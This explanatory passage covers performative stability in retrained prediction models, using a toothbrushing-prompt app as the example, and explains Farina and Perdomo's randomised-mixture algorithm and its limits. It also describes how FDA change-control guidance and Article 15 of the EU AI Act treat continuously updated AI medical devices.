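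A treatment threshold can make a stable model impossible. Suppose the app sends prompts whenever it predicts less than 90 seconds of brushing, and people brush for an average of 100 seconds with prompts and 80 without. When the prediction is below 90, the prompts raise the average to 100, so retraining raises the prediction and the prompts stop. The average then falls to 80, retraining lowers the prediction, and the prompts start again.

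Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random between several models. The mixture is stable if no single model would do much better on the combined data. In the threshold example, the app could predict 89.99 half the time and 90 the other half. The combined data then average 90, and no single prediction lowers the squared error by more than about 0.1.

Their main result is an algorithm that finds a stable mixture for any convex loss, however the model affects the data. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, it needs about d·ln(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. With five parameters and ε = 0.01, that is about 23 deployments, compared with about 10,000 for their previous method with a standard learning algorithm. At one deployment a week, the new algorithm would take about five months and the previous method about 190 years. They also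 prove that, for small ε, no method can do much better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is also stable, so the developer need not choose a model at random.

A performatively stable model can still make unstable decisions for individuals. In the threshold example, the two predictions are almost identical, but one leads to a prompt and the other does not. The mixture ends the cycle of retraining by deciding at random, which gives a decision flip rate of one half. A stable model can also be harmful. If an app stops prompting people who it predicts will brush badly, and they then brush badly, the prediction is accurate and retraining will never correct it. The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but people's reactions to a prompt may depend on how many they have already received.

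### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-based medical devices get future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance, which is not legally binding, asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan can cover both automatic and manual updates. Like the Oralytics protocol, it sets a fixed procedure for updating the model. The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

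Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act became law in 2024, but in December 2026 these duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to August 2028.

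An app that only encourages healthy habits may not count as a medical device under either system. For apps that do count, neither the FDA guidance nor Article 15 sets a numerical threshold for stability. A manufacturer could propose one in its change control plan. For example, the plan could require each update to leave at least 95% of decisions unchanged on a fixed set of past cases, with a separate limit for each patient group. The FDA would then judge whether those limits suit the device.
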